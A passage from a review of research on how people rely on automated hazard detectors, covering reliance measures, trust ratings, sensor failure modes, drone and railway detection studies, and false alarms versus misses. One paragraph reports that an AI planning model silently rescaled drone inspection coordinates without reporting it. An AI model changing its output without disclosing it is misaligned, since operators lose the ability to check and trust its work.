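With a detector that marks 75% of hazards, total misses fall from 20% to 12.5%, but the inspectors overlook 35% of unmarked hazards, up from 20% when they work alone. The total hides this increase. Per 100 hazards, relying on the absence of a mark adds 3.75 misses, while the marks prevent 11.25. If the detector marked fewer than half of the hazards, these inspectors would miss more hazards with it than without it.

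The break-even point holds only if the 5% and 35% stay fixed. But people working with a detector that misses half of all hazards will probably notice and search more carefully, so a weak detector may do less damage than the table indicates.

A more serious problem is that the 20% is an average over all hazards, and detectors tend to miss hazards that people also find hard to spot. Suppose unaided inspectors would miss 15% of the hazards the detector marks and 35% of those it does not. If the detector marks 75% of hazards, the average is still 20%. Inspectors who miss 35% of the unmarked hazards when using the detector are then doing no worse on those hazards than they would without it, even though 35% is above the average. Researchers therefore need unaided results for the same images, or they can choose at random which hazards the detector misses, so that marked and unmarked hazards are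 equally difficult on average.

Even ideal use of a detector can make inspectors miss more of the hazards it leaves unmarked, so a real increase in those misses doesn't prove over-reliance. To diagnose over-reliance, a researcher also has to count the inspectors' false alarms and ask whether they would have done better overall if the detector's silence had influenced them less.

### Changing one's mind after advice

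Many researchers ask participants to judge each case twice, once before seeing the detector's output and once after. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used this sequence and four showed the advice immediately; some did both. The first answer serves as a control for that case, so the researcher can see in which cases the advice changed the participant's mind.

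The usual starting point is the switch fraction: of the cases where the person at first disagreed with the detector, the share in which she changed her answer to match it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves out cases of initial agreement because they do not clearly show reliance. A high switch fraction could be good or bad, however, depending on who was right. Two further measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits to Schemmer and colleagues, separate the possibilities:

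relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers that met right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept after wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice)

Low relative AI reliance points to under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance points to over-reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used both measures with 57 people who audited alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The detector was right on 14 of the 20 alerts. One group saw only its verdicts, another could also consult a dashboard of explanations, and the third could question a chatbot about the evidence.

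| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switch fraction | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

When their first answer was right and the detector's verdict was wrong, people in the chatbot group kept their answer only about one time in nine. The switch fraction and accuracy don't show this, because the first was the same for the chatbot and dashboard groups and the second was nearly the same. Copying the detector on every alert would have been right 70% of the time, so both groups with explanations gained little from thinking for themselves. The self-reliance figures are uncertain, because each person saw at most six wrong verdicts, and a verdict counted only if the person's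 first answer was right.

Relative self-reliance counts every time a person gives in to bad advice as a mistake, even when doing so was reasonable at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a fairer standard that compares people's results with what the person alone or the AI alone would achieve, and with the best possible combination of the two. The researcher must first specify how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Benk and Sokol say that this works only when the decision problem is already defined, which is usually true of a laboratory task and less often of an emergency.

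In hazard detection studies that ask for an answer first, participants search the image before they see the detector's output. This method can show that people abandon a correct judgement when the detector finds nothing, but it cannot show that they never formed one because the detector had found nothing. To measure that, a study has to show the detector's output from the start, as at a checkpoint, and have an unaided group search the same images.

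### What people look at

To measure complacency, researchers can put the raw data behind a button and record whether people open it before they respond to an alarm. They can then compare what each person opened with what that person needed to verify the alarm. This makes checks easy to count, but clicking a button takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, so people may check less in the experiment than they would at work.

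Eye tracking does not add that effort. A camera records where a person's gaze lands and for how long, so a researcher can measure how much of an unframed bag a screener looks at before she clears it, and whether she looks at less when she has a detector. The recording can also show whether a screener who missed a knife cut her search short before her gaze reached it, or looked at it and failed to recognise it. In the second case, her reliance on the absence of a frame may have had nothing to do with the miss.

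### Trust does not stand in for behaviour

Questionnaires are much cheaper than eye trackers. A common choice is the 12-item trust checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which asks how much people agree with statements such as "The system is reliable". Chavaillaz and colleagues used it with a 7-point scale. Screeners averaged 4.3 and students 4.0, which was not a statistically significant difference, although their compliance rates differed by 18 percentage points. Wiczorek and Meyer measured trust with a single question and found that feedback made students follow the detector more without raising their trust in it. Trust after practice weakly predicted how much students relied on green cues (a correlation of 0.31) but did not predict compliance with red ones.

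Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested the link by changing the detector's accuracy as people worked. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80. Participants judged whether images of coloured squares, split 51 to 49, were mostly blue or mostly orange. They answered, saw the detector's output and answered again, 300 times in six blocks. The detector's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust on a sliding scale every ten trials.

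Trust did not change detectably in either group. Dependence, which Holland and colleagues measured as the switch fraction, tended to rise by about two percentage points per block in the group whose detector improved and fall by about three in the group whose detector got worse. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant by itself. Both were in the right direction but far too small, since someone who knew the detector's accuracy would have followed it every time in the 100% block and ignored it in the 50% block.

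Even this modest result has another possible explanation, which is that participants switched whenever they felt unsure. They did not learn whether their answers were right, so they had little way of knowing how accurate the detector was. A perfectly accurate detector disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are often unsure then. A detector that is right half of the time also contradicts many correct answers that people felt sure of. The switch fraction would therefore rise with the detector's accuracy even if nobody noticed any change in accuracy. The flat trust ratings fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that people adjusted their dependence without adjusting their trust.

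Holland and colleagues also excluded people whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, because they judged that these people were probably not engaged. The task was hard, so this may have removed some people who were trying but could not do it alone, and they have the most reason to rely on a detector.

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues for focusing on behaviour, which researchers can observe without guessing at its cause. This is sound advice for measuring over-reliance, but questionnaires are still useful for explaining the different reasons two people may have for the same behaviour.

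### Testing with accurate and misleading AI

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which Ohio State University researchers varied the quality of the AI's advice from case to case. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern from 0 to 10. High concern for emergency patients and low concern for the rest counted as good performance. Participants always saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

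Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, who ran the study, report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergency and non-emergency patients apart without AI. A 100% loss therefore means, roughly, that a misleading prediction moved people's concern by as much as the usual gap between the two kinds of patient, so an emergency would look about as worrying as a routine case. Adding notes to the predictions made little difference.

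These results are for the extremes, so they do not show whether the AI would help or harm on a real ward. If every prediction were either as good as the best (a gain of about 60%) or as bad as the worst (a loss of about 108%), participants would break even when about 36% of predictions misled them. Morey and his colleagues would object to that calculation because a favourable average can hide a rare and disastrous failure. They are right that a hospital needs to know about such failures, but it also needs to know how often they happen.

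The study is better evidence of over-reliance than most because it had an unaided condition with the same patients. Participants without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so those cases contained enough information to judge them correctly, but misleading predictions still led people to misjudge them. The researchers say that participants were not making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. They found that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, but that alone does not rule out reduced effort, since people who barely look at the vital signs will not recognise a bad prediction either.

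The study follows an approach that Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe as measuring how a person and a machine perform together as the challenge increases. Testers plot performance against difficulty instead of reporting a single average, so they can see where performance starts to collapse. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives two minimum requirements that the researchers drew from the study. Tests must evaluate people and AI together, and they must include cases where the AI is weak as well as cases where it is strong. Both requirements make sense for any hazard detector. Morey and Rayo also hope to predict how a team will cope with situations that nobody tested. Ten patients are a weak basis for that, because untested situations may be difficult in a way that none of the ten cases were.

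### What the laboratory leaves out

Experimenters make hazards far more common than they are at work. Half of the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's study were faulty, and half of the bags in the study by Chavaillaz and colleagues held a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues argue that the ratio affects people's bias towards answering yes or no, but not their detection performance. But compliance and reliance on silence are themselves shifts in bias, so the ratio matters here. A screener who has not seen a gun for months probably searches less than a participant who finds one in every second bag, so experiments are likely to understate reliance on silence. They may well overstate compliance, because most alarms are true in the laboratory but false at work.

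The participants are rarely the people who do the job. Raees and Papangelis found novices in 20 of their 22 studies. In the baggage study, the detector raised students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49 but left the screeners' almost unchanged, at 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. If only students had been tested, airports could have expected an improvement that their staff might not show. The Ohio State study had only 12 licensed nurses among its 462 participants, too few to show whether experience protects people from misleading predictions.

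Nobody gets hurt in these experiments when a participant misses a fault. Wiczorek and Meyer's students just lost ten points towards a lottery. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because fear could make people check more carefully or make them follow the first instruction they receive. A few researchers have tried to create a sense of danger, most famously in an evacuation experiment with a robot guide, but ethics committees rightly limit how far they can go.

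Experiments are also short. The baggage study and the bar-judging study each took about an hour, and even testbeds where a robot scouts for danger over repeated missions cover only a small part of a working life. An hour is too short for people to develop the habit of not checking, which builds up over years in which the detector is correctly silent. But it is long enough for feedback to improve performance. With the good detector, feedback after every answer raised the students' d′ from 2.0 to 2.5. A screener who clears a bag with a bomb in it may never find out, so studies with constant feedback probably make people look better at using detectors than they are at work.

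Many studies have no group that works without the detector. All 57 participants in the drone study saw the detector's output, and Holland and colleagues had only a short practice block without one. Because participants in both studies answered before and after seeing the advice, the results can show when it changed someone's mind, but not whether people would have searched harder or made a better first judgement if they had known they would get no advice.

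## How do sensors and object detectors fail, and do users notice?

Outside the laboratory, detectors fail for particular reasons, so the same failures tend to recur. For example, a camera that points the wrong way always misses everything behind it. Often the screen shows no sign of such errors, so users can't adjust to them.

### Where errors enter

A detector catches a hazard only if the hazard is in the sensor's view, the sensor records it clearly, and the software scores it above the alarm threshold. The table shows how each step can fail and what the user sees when it does.

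| Source of error | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard out of view | A gun in a corridor with no camera | Silence, as for an empty corridor |
| Random noise | A grainy image at night | Marks that flicker on and off |
| Drift | A gas sensor that slowly loses sensitivity | A steady, normal-looking reading |
| Poor light or occlusion | A bush that hides most of a person | Silence or a late alarm, over an image that looks poor to her too |
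| Object unlike the training images | A person lying across the rails | A clear image with no mark on the person |
| Misleading confidence score | "90%" on alarms that are true half the time | A number that looks exact |
| Alarm threshold | A score of 0.54 when the detector alarms at 0.55 | Silence, as for a score of 0.01 |

Users who can see the image are most likely to notice a detector's failure when the cause is poor light or occlusion, because they can tell that the conditions are bad. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, lists motion blur, camouflage, odd camera angles and small, distant objects as further problems for detection software, and bad weather is another on railways.

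Sensor drift gives no warning. Suppose a gas detector is set to alarm at a reading of 50, and its sensor loses 1% of its remaining sensitivity each week. After six months it registers 77% of the gas present, so it doesn't alarm until the true level reaches 65. After a year it doesn't alarm until the level reaches 84. The display looks normal throughout, and only a test with a known amount of gas would expose the fault. A sensor that works correctly can also mislead, as when a trackside scanner measures the outside of a wheel bearing that is overheating inside.

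Detection software is prone to errors on objects unlike those in its training images because it gives every image a score, however unusual the image is. If most of the training images showed people standing, the software may score a person lying down as background and a safety vest on a hook as a person. The user sees a sharp picture and has no reason to suspect that the software is more likely to be wrong about this image than the last one.

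Confidence scores are supposed to help users notice errors. A score is well calibrated if, among all the cases that score 0.9, 90% contain a hazard. But a score that is well calibrated in testing can be wrong in use if hazards are rarer there. Suppose a developer tests a gun detector on images of which half contain a gun, and 90% of those scoring 0.9 do contain one. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine. On a camera feed where one image in 1,000 shows a gun, the screen would still show "90%" for an image with that score, but the probability of a gun would be about 0.9%, even if the guns and backgrounds looked just as they did in the test.

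### One silence, several meanings

A hazard that was never in view and a scene that the detector checked and found clear can produce the same silence. To allow for this, a user should multiply the detector's hit rate by its coverage:

overall hit rate = share of hazards in view × hit rate for hazards in view

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the hazards its cameras can see, but the cameras cover only the places where 60% of hazards occur. It then catches 57% of all hazards. If false alarms are rare, the absence of an alarm divides the odds of a hazard by only 2.3, compared with about 20 if the cameras covered every place where hazards occur. A test on images that all show the hazard would measure the 95% detection rate but not the share of hazards that occur outside the cameras' view.

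A simulation of drone reconnaissance shows both kinds of miss. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator types a one-sentence request, such as to check some houses because one might be on fire. An AI model picks places to inspect on an old aerial map, and the system divides them among up to five drones. As each drone flies, a smaller model scores a camera frame every 16 metres for signs of the incident. The operator receives the frame and its location if the score passes a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.55 and 0.74 depending on the type of incident.

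The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%). In five of the 11 failures, the planning model placed no inspection point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the scoring model did not report it. In both cases, the operator gets no picture of the fire. She could catch a planning failure before take-off, because the system shows her the inspection points on the map, but she could not catch a scoring failure this way. If she had confirmed that the routes covered everything worth checking, the chance of a miss would have fallen from 4.3% to 2.4% (6 in 250).

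More frames would probably not have helped much with those six. Each frame covers about 170 metres of ground, so something directly under the route should appear in around ten frames in a row. If the scoring model had a random 50% chance of missing it in each frame, it would miss it in all ten only about once in 1,000 passes. The actual rate was six in 250, so something about those scenes probably kept every score low, unless the drones passed over only the edge of them. Lowering the threshold might have recovered some of these incidents, but the operator already had many frames to check. The typical mission returned 37, and the median share that showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills.

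That 57% also casts doubt on whether the scores can be read as probabilities. Only frames that scored at least 0.55 reached the operator, and many presumably scored well above that, so if the scores were calibrated, well over 55% of those frames should have shown a wildfire. But the wildfire test used only five maps, so this is weak evidence.

The drones' overall success rate was 95.7%, but it varied widely by type of emergency. Sautenkov and colleagues' counts show that the drones failed to locate seven of 210 house fires and four of 15 vehicle collisions, but located every wildfire and oil spill. An operator who knew only the overall rate would trust the system too much with collisions. The counts are weaker evidence than the number of missions suggests, because most missions reused the same 30 maps, and one difficult map could account for several failures.

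Every mission in the study by Sautenkov and colleagues contained an incident, so the study cannot show how often an operator who receives no picture of a fire would be right to conclude that there is none. The researchers also did not report how many other frames the failed missions returned. An operator who looks through a dozen pictures of harmless roofs may well think that the drones searched thoroughly. The researchers tested no operators, and they describe all their claims about operators as hypotheses for a later study.

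In an early version, the planning model wrote its own code for dispatching the drones, and it once rescaled the coordinates of the inspection points without reporting the change. This shifted every route and would have been especially hard to spot. The researchers then moved that step from the model to fixed software.

### Which errors come to light?

People mostly notice the errors that they could have avoided themselves. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposite ways a harder task can affect how much a person relies on an aid. She may find the task harder too and rely on the aid more, sometimes even where she would have judged better alone. Or she may see the aid make more errors and rely on it less. The second effect requires errors that she can see. If a bag is so cluttered that neither the detector nor the screener finds the bomb, the screener learns nothing about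 the detector from the miss.

This makes a user's own experience a biased sample of the detector's errors. She remembers mainly errors in cases she found easy, and not the errors that she and the detector both made, which are the ones that cause the harm.

People using a detector can also overlook errors that they would have caught without help, or that might be obvious to someone checking the detector. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked participants to look for cancers in mammograms with the help of computer prompts. Participants missed fewer cancers when the prompts were correct, but missed a large proportion when the prompts were wrong, even though the evidence was still in the image. In the later experiments, where participants looked for a range of masses, prompts that failed to mark the target led to more misses and more false alarms.

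Feedback makes errors much easier to notice. In Madhavan's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 40 students searched 400 simulated X-ray images for knives, which appeared in 20% of them. Each image stayed on the screen for four seconds, then an automated system gave its verdict, the student answered, and the screen showed whether the answer was right. The students weren't told that the system was right 90% of the time in one half of the session and 70% in the other. Their average trust was 6.72 for the more accurate half and 5.77 for the less accurate one, so on the whole they noticed. In the study by Holland and colleagues, participants never learned whether they were right, and their trust showed no detectable change while their detector's accuracy varied between 50% and 100%.

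The students' behaviour changed too little, though. They agreed with 65% of the system's alarms when it was 90% accurate and 57% when it was 70% accurate. If the system made errors at the same rate on bags with and without knives, about 69% of its alarms were true at 90% accuracy but only 37% at 70%, so at the lower accuracy the students must have accepted at least 20 false alarms in every 100 alarms. They had noticed that the system was weaker, but either they could not tell which alarms to doubt, or they did not realise how much a drop in accuracy raises the share of alarms that are false when most bags are harmless.

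### How people judge the errors they see

Müller studied how people judge a detector when its misses are as easy as possible to notice. She showed people scenes beside railway tracks and asked them to rate software that was supposed to find every person in the picture. The software was fictitious, and Müller placed all the marks by hand, which let her choose exactly who went undetected.

Each of the three experiments had 33 new participants, recruited through a university pool, and 48 sequences of ten still images taken from video. The scenes contained one to 15 people. A red ellipse covered each person the detector had supposedly found. For each image, participants saw the original and marked versions side by side and rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. They then watched the sequence again, rated it as a whole and explained the rating in writing.

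The first experiment compared perfect detection with two kinds of miss. In a plausible miss, the detector failed to mark someone who was hard to see or recognise, for example because they were far away, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In an implausible miss, it failed to mark someone in plain sight. The second experiment replaced the implausible misses with false alarms, in which the detector marked everyone correctly but also marked an object such as a poster or a safety vest. The third put plausible misses and false alarms into the same sequences. The table gives the average ratings of whole sequences.

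| What the detector did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked everyone, and nothing else | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Plausible miss | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Implausible miss | 53.9 | – | – |
| False alarm | – | 78.8 | – |
| Plausible miss and false alarm | – | – | 65.1 |
| Plausible miss on the track, under 40 m away | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| Plausible miss off the track, over 80 m away | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

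In the first experiment, a plausible miss lowered participants' ratings of the detector by about 29 points, and an implausible one lowered them by 12 more. Participants made some allowance for difficulty. Among plausible misses, ratings averaged 56 when the person was fairly easy to detect and around 70 when detection was harder. But missing even a barely visible person lowered the rating by about 25 points.

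The position of the missed person mattered far more. Ratings differed by 40 to 46 points in all three experiments between missing someone on the track right in front of the train and missing someone far off to the side. Comparing these extremes maximizes the difference, but it was still large among plausible misses less than 40 metres away in the first experiment, where those on the track scored 36 and those beside it scored 69.

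Yet an instruction video had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and that its only task was to detect people. Many seem to have rated it as a system for preventing collisions anyway. Some took points off because it had marked people who were obviously safe. Others wanted it to mark a pram on the track, which was outside its task. Among Madhavan's students, those who read about how their system worked, including that nobody had yet established its credibility, trusted it more than those who read nothing (6.90 against 5.59). Stating a limit in the instructions does not seem to guarantee that people will take it into account.

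Position could even matter more than visibility. For people on the track less than 40 metres away, plausible misses scored lower (36) than implausible ones (45), though one would expect participants to be angrier when the missed person was in plain sight. Müller did not test this difference, and the two averages come from different scenes, so it may be due to chance. The result still shows that such ratings are a poor guide to which people are hard for the software to detect.

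Some of the participants' other rating patterns are also hard to defend. They rated a detector higher when it missed a person in only two of the ten images than when it missed her in more, but the number of misses above two made no significant difference, so missing her in three images was rated about as badly as never finding her. Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of their own ratings for the individual images, by 15 points for implausible misses. They rated a perfect detector no higher for finding 15 people than for finding one, apparently because they started from full marks and subtracted.

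False alarms lowered scores by about 16 points, roughly half as much as misses did. Danger accounted for most of that difference. Misses away from the track scored lower than false alarms only when they were close to the train. A false alarm that accompanied a plausible miss lowered the score by a further six points. Müller compares this with a drop of 21 points for false alarms alone, but the averages she reports give 16. With either figure, the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the two separate drops.

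The groups were small and the scenes few, so several influences overlap. Large groups often included people crossing the track, which probably explains why ratings fell again when eight or more people were present. Plausible misses tended to come early in a sequence, before a distant person had grown larger, whereas in implausible misses the detector often lost someone it had already found. Participants may therefore have marked the detector down for inconsistency as much as for the obviousness of the miss. None of them was a train driver or a safety auditor. Their only task was to look for errors, with the original image beside the marked one. A bored supervisor might not notice the same misses, so the ratings show only how people judge misses once they see them.

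### When is "anyone could have seen that" a fair complaint?

Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found that errors on easy items damage trust the most. Müller reports that people distrusted detectors and underestimated their reliability when the detectors failed on images that looked easy to a human, and that misses and false alarms on these images had similar effects. In a later paper, Madhavan also reports a 2007 finding that an aid that made easy errors lost trust even when it was more accurate overall than a person working alone.

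Müller's results point the same way, since implausible misses scored lower than plausible ones, but the effect was modest compared with that of danger. The measures also differed, as Madhavan and colleagues asked how much people trusted the detector, while Müller asked for a rating of each performance. An obvious blunder may lower that rating by only 12 points more than an excusable one and still do far more harm to trust. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to automated agents' errors, links this to salience, because an error stands out when the task is easy for the person watching. The first failure someone sees also strongly affects how they treat the system afterwards. Zhang and colleagues mention a related explanation, that people expect automation to be flawless, so any error counts for more than it should.

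What looks easy to a person is a misleading guide to a detector's performance when the two have difficulty with different things. An X-ray machine can use estimates of atomic number that no screener could make by eye, but fail on an outline that she recognises instantly. She can therefore infer little about how the machine performs on other images from how easy she finds that one.

An operator who judges detectors by the errors she notices can also prefer the wrong one. Suppose that out of 100 hazards, detector A misses ten that are obvious to her, and detector B misses five that she cannot see. She notices all of A's errors and none of B's, so she trusts B. If she searches every image herself, A is the better choice, because she finds everything it misses, while B's five misses go undetected. But if she stops looking whenever the detector reports nothing, ten hazards go undetected with A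 and only five with B. A driverless train has no driver to notice A's ten misses, even if they are people in plain view on the track.

However, an obvious miss can be a good reason to suspect the detector. Most people near a railway are in plain sight most of the time, so a detector that fails on them will fail often. If a detector that has worked well for months suddenly misses a man standing in daylight, the most likely causes include a dirty lens, a camera that has slipped or a frozen picture, any of which would affect the next case too. Checking the equipment is more sensible than trusting the detector slightly less, which would be an overreaction to a one-off miss and far too small a response to a frozen camera.

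Müller's participants gave more weight to a missed person on the track than to one on the platform. That is reasonable when deciding whether a train is safe to run, but she had asked a different question. An engineer who wants to know whether the person detector works needs to count every miss equally, because software that overlooks a small figure beside the track will probably overlook the same figure on the track.

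The participants' leniency towards distant people is harder to justify. In the first experiment, the average rating for plausible misses on the track rose from 36 for people under 40 metres away to 62 for people more than 80 metres away. Müller suggests that a train might still have time to brake for someone further off. That holds at low speed, and most of her scenes came from a shunting yard. But a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 36 km/h and 200 metres from 72 km/h. On a faster line, detecting someone at 40 metres is too late to prevent a collision, so missing them at a greater distance, which participants tended to forgive, can be fatal.

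## Do false alarms or misses do more damage?

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A miss is usually the more dangerous error in itself, but both kinds of error also change how people treat the detector afterwards, and several experiments suggest that false alarms do more harm in that way. How far this holds depends on whether people can find the hazards without help.

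### The independence hypothesis

Under Meyer's distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give people a reason to doubt alarms, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they give people a reason to doubt silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) write in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that Meyer implied this without stating it.

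The usual explanation is that misses and false alarms affect attention differently, so misses should harm an operator's other tasks and false alarms should harm the response to faults. For example, a pilot might fly a drone by remote control while also watching its gauges for faults with a detector's help. If the detector often misses faults, she has to keep checking the gauges while it is silent, and her flying suffers. If it raises many false alarms but never misses a fault, she can ignore the gauges until an alarm sounds, so her flying should be fine, but she will respond to alarms slowly or not at all.

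A rational user would follow this pattern only if the detector made just one kind of error. The explosives detector described earlier catches 75% of bombs and alarms on 7% of harmless bags, so its silence divides the odds of a bomb by 0.93/0.25, or 3.7. If it alarmed on 50% of harmless bags and still caught 75% of bombs, its silence would divide the odds by 0.50/0.25, or 2. The extra false alarms would make silence less informative, so a screener would be right to trust it less. A fair test needs a detector that never misses, because its silence always means there is no bomb, however many false alarms it raises.

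### False alarms that damaged both responses

Early drone simulations gave some evidence against the hypothesis. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while using detectors that were right 60% of the time. The detector with many false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, an effect the hypothesis predicts only for misses. But pilots in these early studies typically encountered only two or three errors of a given kind, too few for a firm conclusion.

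Dixon and colleagues therefore exposed people to far more detector errors in a 2007 study in *Human Factors*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each 30-second trial they had to judge whether the gauge had left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no detector. The other three had a detector that gave spoken warnings, and the researchers told each group whether its detector was perfect or which kind of error it made.

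| | No detector | Perfect | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Students' d′ for faults | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a fault | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a fault after a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

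The results for misses matched the hypothesis. Students with the miss-prone detector responded to its rare alarms as quickly as students with the perfect one, so misses had not reduced their compliance. But they tracked the target less well, because they were watching the gauge for faults the detector might miss.

Students whose detector gave false alarms took four times as long to act on a true alarm as students with the perfect detector. They also tracked the target badly before any alarm had sounded, even though their detector never missed a fault and they had no need to look at the gauge. Their average tracking error in those periods was 243, against 182 with the miss-prone detector and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the study shows that false alarms hurt tracking, but not that they hurt it more than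 misses did.

The students may have had a reason to look at the gauge early, though. Its safe range changed at the start of every trial, and an alarm followed in 72 of the 80 trials. Since 44% of those alarms were false, a student might read the new range in advance to help her judge the alarm. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that these students responded more slowly, not faster. However, checking an alarm takes longer than believing it, even with preparation. The students may therefore have tracked poorly because they doubted the alarms, not because they doubted the silences.

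The samples were also small, with about eight students in each group, so a weak effect of misses on compliance could easily have gone undetected. In a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice, people searched aerial photographs for weapons, and misses did reduce compliance, though less than they reduced reliance on silence.

### Crying wolf, or good sense?

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when people lose trust in a detector after many false alarms and then disregard a real emergency. Researchers often treat this as a failing, but another view is that ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be rational, given the chance that it is real and the burden of responding.

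Both views can be right, depending on which response the alarm is meant to trigger. A gun alarm too weak to justify an evacuation can still justify a quick look at the camera feed. A guard who skips even that look puts others in danger, though skipping it may suit him, since he does all the checking and other people bear most of the risk.

People who can check alarms mostly do so. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), cite two experiments in which participants cross-checked most alarms from an unreliable detector instead of ignoring them. The students in Dixon's false-alarm group accepted 93% of the true alarms, but only after a delay that suggests they were checking the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms, even though they seemed to have lost faith in the detector.

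The two views make different predictions about silence. Someone who reasons about alarms will discount only the alarms, whereas someone who has lost trust in the whole machine will also doubt its silence. An earlier experiment that Wiczorek and Meyer cite separates the two views more clearly than Dixon's. Students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red cue if the detector had found it and a green cue if it had not. For two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Red cues were right 95% of the time for one of these groups and 75% for the other. Only the group with the more accurate red cues relied on green cues to a measurable degree, because false alarms had made the other group doubt green cues that were just as accurate.

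### Why false alarms might weigh more

One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. People can tell when a siren sounds and there is no fire, but they may never discover that a system missed a hazard. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* lists the visibility of errors as one factor that can change how much people depend on automation.

In 2011, Rice and Jason McCarley tested this by making both kinds of error equally visible. People screened simulated X-ray images of baggage with a detector that gave every verdict, positive or negative, as a text message, and they received feedback on their own answer after each image. Two detectors were equally reliable, but one was prone to false alarms and the other to misses. People still performed worse with the false-alarm-prone detector and made less use of it. In a second experiment, the gap shrank when the researchers worded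 false alarms as neutral messages rather than explicit misjudgements. Part of the damage therefore seems to come from the wording of false alarms, which a designer can change without affecting the detector's accuracy.

An attempt to repeat the result only partly succeeded. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* describes a similar baggage task in which a points system encouraged people to be cautious, bold or neither, to test whether they preferred a detector that shared their bias. Whatever their bias, they responded faster to images with a target when they had the miss-prone detector. The independence hypothesis predicts this, since alarms from such a detector are more often true. But neither speed nor accuracy showed that false alarms were worse in general.

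The other explanation is that people may be so afraid of missing something dangerous that any sign of unreliability, whether a false alarm or a miss, makes them stop trusting the detector's silence to mean there is no danger.

Some of the evidence for this fragility depends on how one measures the drop in reliability. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that compliance with alarms fell by about 25% when the alarms' predictive value dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell by about as much when its predictive value dropped only five points, from 98% to 93%. But the share of wrong alarms had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences had risen 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to the proportional increase in errors, reliance on silence was no more fragile than compliance with alarms.

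### Checking again

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) tested whether the same asymmetry appears when people can look again. Seventy-two students saw a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and had to say whether it contained a 3. A detector's result appeared below the picture. Students could answer at once or give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

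The detectors differed in how often their two verdicts were right:

| Detector | "Target" verdicts that were right | "No target" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% |
| Prone to false alarms | 60% | 80% |
| Prone to misses | 80% | 60% |

Half of the students read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same in both versions, so only the story made one task seem riskier.

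With the false-alarm-prone detector, students in the cancer version often rechecked both verdicts, including the "no target" verdicts that were right 80% of the time. Students in the tissue version rechecked much less, and about equally often after each verdict. With the miss-prone detector, students mainly rechecked "no target" verdicts, and the version made no clear difference. Students with the neutral detector also rechecked "no target" verdicts more often, although both verdicts were equally accurate.

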